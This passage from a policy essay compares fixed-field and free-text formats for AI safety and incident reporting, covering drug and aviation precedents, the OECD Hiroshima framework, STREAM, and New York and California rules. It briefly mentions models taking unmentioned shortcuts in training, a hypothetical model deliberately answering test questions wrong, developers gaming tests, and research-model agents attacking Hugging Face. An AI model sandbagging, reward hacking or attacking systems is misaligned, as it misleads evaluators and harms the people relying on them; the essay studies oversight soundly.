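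Its design differs from the AI laws in three useful ways. It collects near misses, so people can report hazards before anyone is hurt. The reports come from individuals, who may notice things their employer would prefer not to discuss. And people who report get a small benefit, whereas an AI company that reports an incident mainly creates evidence against itself. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but that protection is more suited to accusing an employer than to describing an odd event that might turn out to matter.

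The comparison with aviation has limits. Airlines fly similar aircraft under shared rules, so one crew's warning is immediately useful to another. An AI developer's near miss may depend on its own software, and describing it could reveal trade secrets or a method of attack.

### Codes and letters in drug safety

Free text can also reveal a pattern before anyone has a category for it. In December 1961, the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote a short letter to *The Lancet* about thalidomide, a drug that some of his patients had taken during pregnancy. He reported severe abnormalities in almost 20% of their babies, compared with a usual rate of about 1.5% for abnormalities of all kinds, and asked whether other doctors had seen the same thing. The manufacturer was already withdrawing the drug when the letter appeared, after warnings that included one from the German doctor Widukind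 Lenz, who, like McBride, had noticed the pattern without a form.

Drug regulators later built systems to find patterns that no single doctor could see. One common method compares how often a side effect appears in reports on one drug with how often it appears in reports on all other drugs. If 10 of the 200 reports on a new drug mention liver failure (5%), compared with 0.5% of reports on other drugs, the ratio is 10, which is high enough to investigate.

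Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) tested this on 15 new drugs in Britain and found 481 unusually frequent combinations of a drug and a side effect. Of these, 70% were known side effects and 13% probably came from the patient's illness. The other 17%, or 80 combinations, needed further investigation. Counting coded reports can reveal new risks, which is the best argument against relying entirely on narrative to find them. But counting works only if reporters give the same problem the same code. If half the doctors in the example had chosen "jaundice", the ratio for liver failure would have fallen to 5.

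The method also needs many reports. With perhaps a dozen frontier developers, a regulator could go years without enough incidents of one kind for such a ratio to be informative. Counts within a company are more promising, because one training run can include thousands of attempts. Google's warning was a count of this kind. It showed that the share of unmentioned shortcuts had tripled, which no single transcript could have shown.

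### What neither format can fix

Most events never reach a reporting system. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that a median of 94% went unreported. The US General Accounting Office estimated in 1986 that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of medical device problems to the FDA. AI companies may do better because they keep detailed logs, but only if somebody looks through them.

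Under-reporting also makes trends misleading. If ASRS receives twice as many reports of near-collisions this year, pilots may have had more of them, or may have become more willing to report them. NASA warns users not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens.

A warning in a report is of little use if nobody reads it. The inspector general of the US health department found in 2009 that the FDA didn't consistently read device reports promptly. The number of reports had doubled in four years, to about 150,000 in 2007. Officials can read a few dozen frontier AI reports closely, but if the system covered every business using AI agents, they would soon fall behind, as the FDA did. Software could read the text for them, as it did for Lalani and colleagues, but it finds only what its users tell it to look for or recognise as strange.

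Embedding outside evaluators in a company could reduce some of these problems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would check its safety practices and report incidents, though their usefulness will depend on what they agree not to investigate. They wouldn't have to wait for an injury or for a model to pass 10^26 operations before reporting a problem, and they could notice one that the company's own staff had come to see as normal.

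## Can one report combine fixed fields and free text?

Several organisations have designed reports that combine fixed fields and free text. The designs differ mainly in whether they standardise the questions, the details that accompany an answer, or the answers themselves.

### Common questions with open answers

The G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and later agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Since February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body, has collected and published reports on how organisations follow the code. The first questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections. It marked only one as yes/no, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. By May 2026, 25 organisations had taken part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google,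 Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) published for new participants.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 24 reports and found the answers hard to compare, even though every organisation had answered the same questions. The reports ranged from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. A third of the reports used links heavily, sometimes in place of an answer, and a company can change a linked page after it submits the report.

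Part of the problem was how the questions were worded. Many took the form "does your organization do X?", so companies confirmed, for example, that they had privacy policies but wrote little about what the policies involved. Other questions combined several. A single box covered the metrics a company uses to evaluate risk, whether a wide range of people can report vulnerabilities to it, and whether it rewards them for doing so. A company could write 300 words on metrics and skip the rest without leaving the box empty.

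Even the more detailed answers seldom included figures such as error rates, and most organisations didn't clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned. Bogen and colleagues recommended a mix of structured and open questions, more quantitative measures and examples of good answers.

The OECD launched version 2.0 on May 28, 2026. It combines multiple choice with written answers, and has separate questions for companies that develop models and companies that use them. It was mainly meant to attract more participants, especially small businesses, and 57 organisations had pledged to use it by the launch. The OECD (2026) listed Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them, but not Anthropic or Google. The OECD planned to analyse the reports it received by September 1, which should give the first evidence on whether combining the two formats produces more specific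 answers.

### A checklist for test results

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard that Reed and colleagues used to assess three companies' reports, covers a much narrower subject. It lists what a company should disclose when it reports a biological or chemical benchmark result. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat the test is relevant to, how the test works, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the scores, what to compare them with, and how the company interpreted them. Each criterion is worth one point, or half a point if the report includes only the minimum. The drafters consulted 23 experts, some from AI companies, and supplied a three-page template.

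Some criteria require a number and others a paragraph, but the drafters tried to make all of them hard to satisfy with generic text. For instance, they asked about the question-writers' experience in the field and whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key, rather than how a company developed its test. Companies must also put the information in the model report itself and get no credit for linking to it.

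One criterion is that the report include a sample question with an answer. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but didn't include a sample. Reed and colleagues pointed out that readers couldn't tell whether the test required the model to recall facts or to plan. One example would have helped, even with the dangerous details blacked out, and the other 32 questions could have stayed private.

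STREAM measures how well a company describes a test, so a report on a badly flawed test can get full marks if it gives readers enough information to discover the flaws. The standard leaves out red-team testing and studies of whether a model helps real people, and it doesn't specify which benchmarks a company should run. Scoring still takes some judgement, and Reed and colleagues had to put a few disagreements to a vote.

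### A form for incidents

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes an incident report form that anyone could fill in, including users and victims. It selects 29 items from 88 candidates found in four existing systems, which include a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the systems, and the other 19 filled gaps.

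The form starts with free-text fields for a title and a description. Most later fields are coded choices, such as the type of harm and the industry, and many of the lists include "other". Several checkboxes open a short text field, so someone who ticks "incident linked to the training data" also explains how. The last item is for any additional information.

This design could record events that the state laws miss. It defines an incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events", which would include a mistake repeated in thousands of banks' programs. The severity menu also has a "hazard" option for near misses, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm.

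Only seven of the 29 items are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's role, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date and the name of the system are optional. That suits a bystander who may know neither, but a developer could submit a complete report without naming its model. Perset and colleagues expected national authorities to adapt the form, for example by making more items mandatory or by asking people with privileged access about causes.

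JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a law-firm tracker, noted in 2025 that it remained to be seen whether any government would adopt the criteria, and there is no clear sign that one has since.

### Could software fill in the form?

Regulators could use software to extract data from system cards, as the AI Transparency Atlas did, and let developers write as they like. The AI company Imbue used GPT-4 similarly on 1,198 comments sent to a US agency. Imbue had the model answer 15 set questions about each comment at least three times, then took the most common answer to each.

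To check the results, Imbue's staff answered the questions themselves for 18 comments, which is a small sample. If the model got a particular question wrong 10% of the time, it would still have about a 15% chance of getting all 18 right. Imbue also excluded the 15 comments longer than 20,000 characters, and a 200-page system card is many times longer than that. Newer models can read much longer documents and make fewer mistakes, but a regulator would still need a larger check, using documents as long and technical as those it would receive.

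Even a perfect model couldn't recover what a company left out of its report. Similarly, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds incidents in news coverage, so it misses those that journalists never hear about.

If a regulator's software misreads a system card and records a score of 44% as 59%, the company hasn't made a false statement and may not be responsible for the error. A safer process would be for the company to draft the entries with software, then check and sign them. The regulator could run its own software on the same document and ask about any differences. That comparison would have caught the mismatch between the text and the table in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex card.

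### Redesigning one item

California and New York require large developers to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A company could cover biological weapons in one sentence, such as "our evaluations found no meaningful increase in risk". The table shows how an imaginary developer, Alder, might complete a stricter version for a virology test with 200 questions.

| Part | Question | Alder's answer |
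|---|---|---|
| Field | How many biological-risk tests did you run on this model? | 3 (one form for each) |
| Field | Questions used, out of the total | 200 of 200 |
| Field | Score with one attempt, no tools and safeguards off | 30%, plus or minus 6 points |
| Field | Human experts' score on the same questions | 40% |
| Field | Score you would treat as dangerous, and the date you chose it | 35%, March 3 |
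| Field | Date of the test | April 10 |
| Required explanation | Why does the result support your conclusion, and what result would have changed it? Include a sample question. | Up to 300 words |
| Catch-all question | What did the testers notice that the other answers leave out? Who asked them? | Free text, with a name |

The fields let readers compare the result with other companies' results. Birch, Alder's rival, reported 97% after allowing ten attempts at each question. With these fields, Birch would also have to give its score for one attempt, and most of the gap between the two companies' scores might disappear. The two dates show that Alder chose its danger level before it saw the score. The first field makes it harder for a company to run three tests and report only the most reassuring one.

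The explanation covers what the fields can't settle. Alder's score is below the 35% danger level, but the margin of error runs from about 24% to 36%, so the model's true ability could be above that level. Alder has to explain why it still considers the model safe, so that readers can judge its argument. It might point to lower scores on the other two tests, or admit that it needs a longer test. If the report had no explanation, readers would see the problem but not Alder's answer to it, and if it had no fixed fields, Alder might have left out the margin of error.

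The catch-all question is for unexpected findings. Suppose the testers saw the model work out the right answer to 12 questions in its written reasoning and then give a wrong answer to each. The 30% score would still be accurate, since the model answered 60 of the 200 questions correctly. But no field would show that counting those 12 as correct would raise the total to 72, or 36%, which is above the danger level. Asking who spoke to the testers makes it a little harder to write "nothing further" without checking.

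The form would fit on two pages, and Alder could attach it to a system card of any length. But the form wouldn't make the test good or stop Alder from lying.

### What can regulators prescribe already?

New York has the most room to act without a new statute. Under the text from the New York State Senate, the state's office prescribes the form of the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". The act also lists the owners, addresses and contacts that the statement must identify. The office could argue that it may ask for more, such as how much computation the developer used in its largest training run. If it did, a much larger run would require a new filing, because a developer has to renew the statement after any material change. A developer could reply that the list shows the legislature had only corporate details in mind.

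The act also lets the office make rules to implement it and "consider additional reporting or publication requirements". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) highlighted this power. The act's examples include further information after a critical safety incident and sending safety frameworks to the office. Sending the frameworks could be particularly useful because the office would have its own copy of each version, even if the developer later removed an old one from its website.

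It is less clear whether New York could require a layout for public reports. A rule that forced a company to rearrange its system card might conflict with the clause that allows the required information to appear anywhere in the card. A rule requiring a short form in addition to the card would probably be easier to defend. Even then, a company might argue that the office's power to "consider" requirements doesn't let it impose them.

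California's law doesn't have a similar clause. The Office of Emergency Services could add fields to its portal, but a developer could probably leave blank any that the statute doesn't require. In Europe, the AI Office could publish a template for the Model Report, as the Commission has already done for serious incidents. A company that has signed the Code would have a good reason to use the template, since a report in the regulator's format is less likely to prompt questions.

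### California's November reports

Two reports in November 2026 dealt with what California should do next. In the first, published on November 10, Singer and colleagues wrote that lawmakers face a dilemma, because rules made too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing that evidence. They argued that California's early choices, including how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents, will shape its approach for years.

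Both choices depend partly on format. For example, an official who receives 20 incident reports in a week needs to know which to read first. A yes/no field for "is the model still out of control?" would help more than a well-written account with that fact on the third page. The writers are close to the people who will make these decisions. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is now at OpenAI.

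The second report came from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. According to the Governor of California, it recommends that:

- the state, and not the companies, set baseline safety standards
- companies undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment
- companies report more kinds of safety incident
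- companies have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state be able to order a shutdown in an emergency
- the state be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input

These are recommendations, and most would need legislation. Newsom's last term ends in January 2027, so the outcome will depend largely on the next governor. The announcement didn't cover the format of reports, but a baseline standard could specify one. If the state named a test and the conditions for running it, every developer would have a comparable score to report. Independent testers could then check the score, which would do more for its credibility than any change to the form.

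Newsom has told state agencies to speed up work under two recent laws that provide some of what independent checks would need. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

### Sharing reports between states

Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to one state office and stay confidential, so officials elsewhere may never learn what is in them. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that New York share these documents with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan is especially concerned about models that companies use internally, which may be more advanced than their public products and have fewer safeguards. Most of the agents that attacked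 Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never released.

New York's act already lets the office share both kinds of report with other government bodies. The act exempts the shared reports from New York's public records law but can't exempt them from another state's, so New York would probably want a confidentiality agreement before sharing reports with another state.

Sharing summaries would make their format more important. An official in Albany who finds a summary unclear can call the contact named in the company's disclosure statement, but an official in another state has only the document, and the company has no duty to answer that state's questions. Other officials could quickly see whether a summary concerned them if it had a few common fields, such as the model's name, the period covered and whether the company found a risk above its own threshold.

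### Cost, secrecy and stale forms

Stricter forms take time to complete. Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives, so usually at most about 18 apply to a single test. Another five can be answered once for the whole report. A developer with ten tests would therefore have about 185 answers to write. At an assumed 15 minutes each, that is roughly 46 hours, compared with the average of at least 333 hours a year that BIS expected its reports to take. The 46-hour estimate assumes the developer already has the information. If it never measured how human experts perform, doing so would take far more work than writing the answer.

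Free text also has drawbacks. People told Bogen and colleagues that the open questions in the Hiroshima framework could put companies off, because staff had to spend time deciding what to include. The Japanese ministry's guide describes the multiple-choice answers in version 2.0 as easier to complete. But small companies may struggle with a long form of either kind, which is a reason to ask only large developers the detailed questions.

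Companies also worry that disclosure will reveal trade secrets or help criminals. A form can reduce both risks if it uses ranges, as the EU's does for model size, or if sensitive answers go only to officials. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. Readers can also tell more easily what kind of fact has been redacted, such as the number of questions in a test, when it is blacked out on a form rather than in the middle of a paragraph.

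The objection that forms freeze early practice is harder to answer. A form from 2024 would have had boxes for training compute and multiple-choice scores, and might have had nothing on agents that send each other messages. Regulators can revise a form more easily in a regulation or on a website than in a statute. The OECD replaced its questionnaire after less than 16 months, and STREAM is labeled "version 1" because it was expected to change. But each revision makes new answers harder to compare with old ones. A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping a small core of fields unchanged for several years and revising the rest annually, using the catch-all answers to decide what to add.

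Developers may also write just enough to satisfy the form. Bogen and colleagues found that some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave less detailed answers than they could have, and pointed readers to documents they had already published. Developers could also game set tests. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, whose results were numbers that would fit easily in a fixed field. An AI developer could train a model to do badly on the one virology test in the form. Regulators could make this harder by keeping some questions secret and having someone else run the test, but they would then need expert testers and early access to the model.
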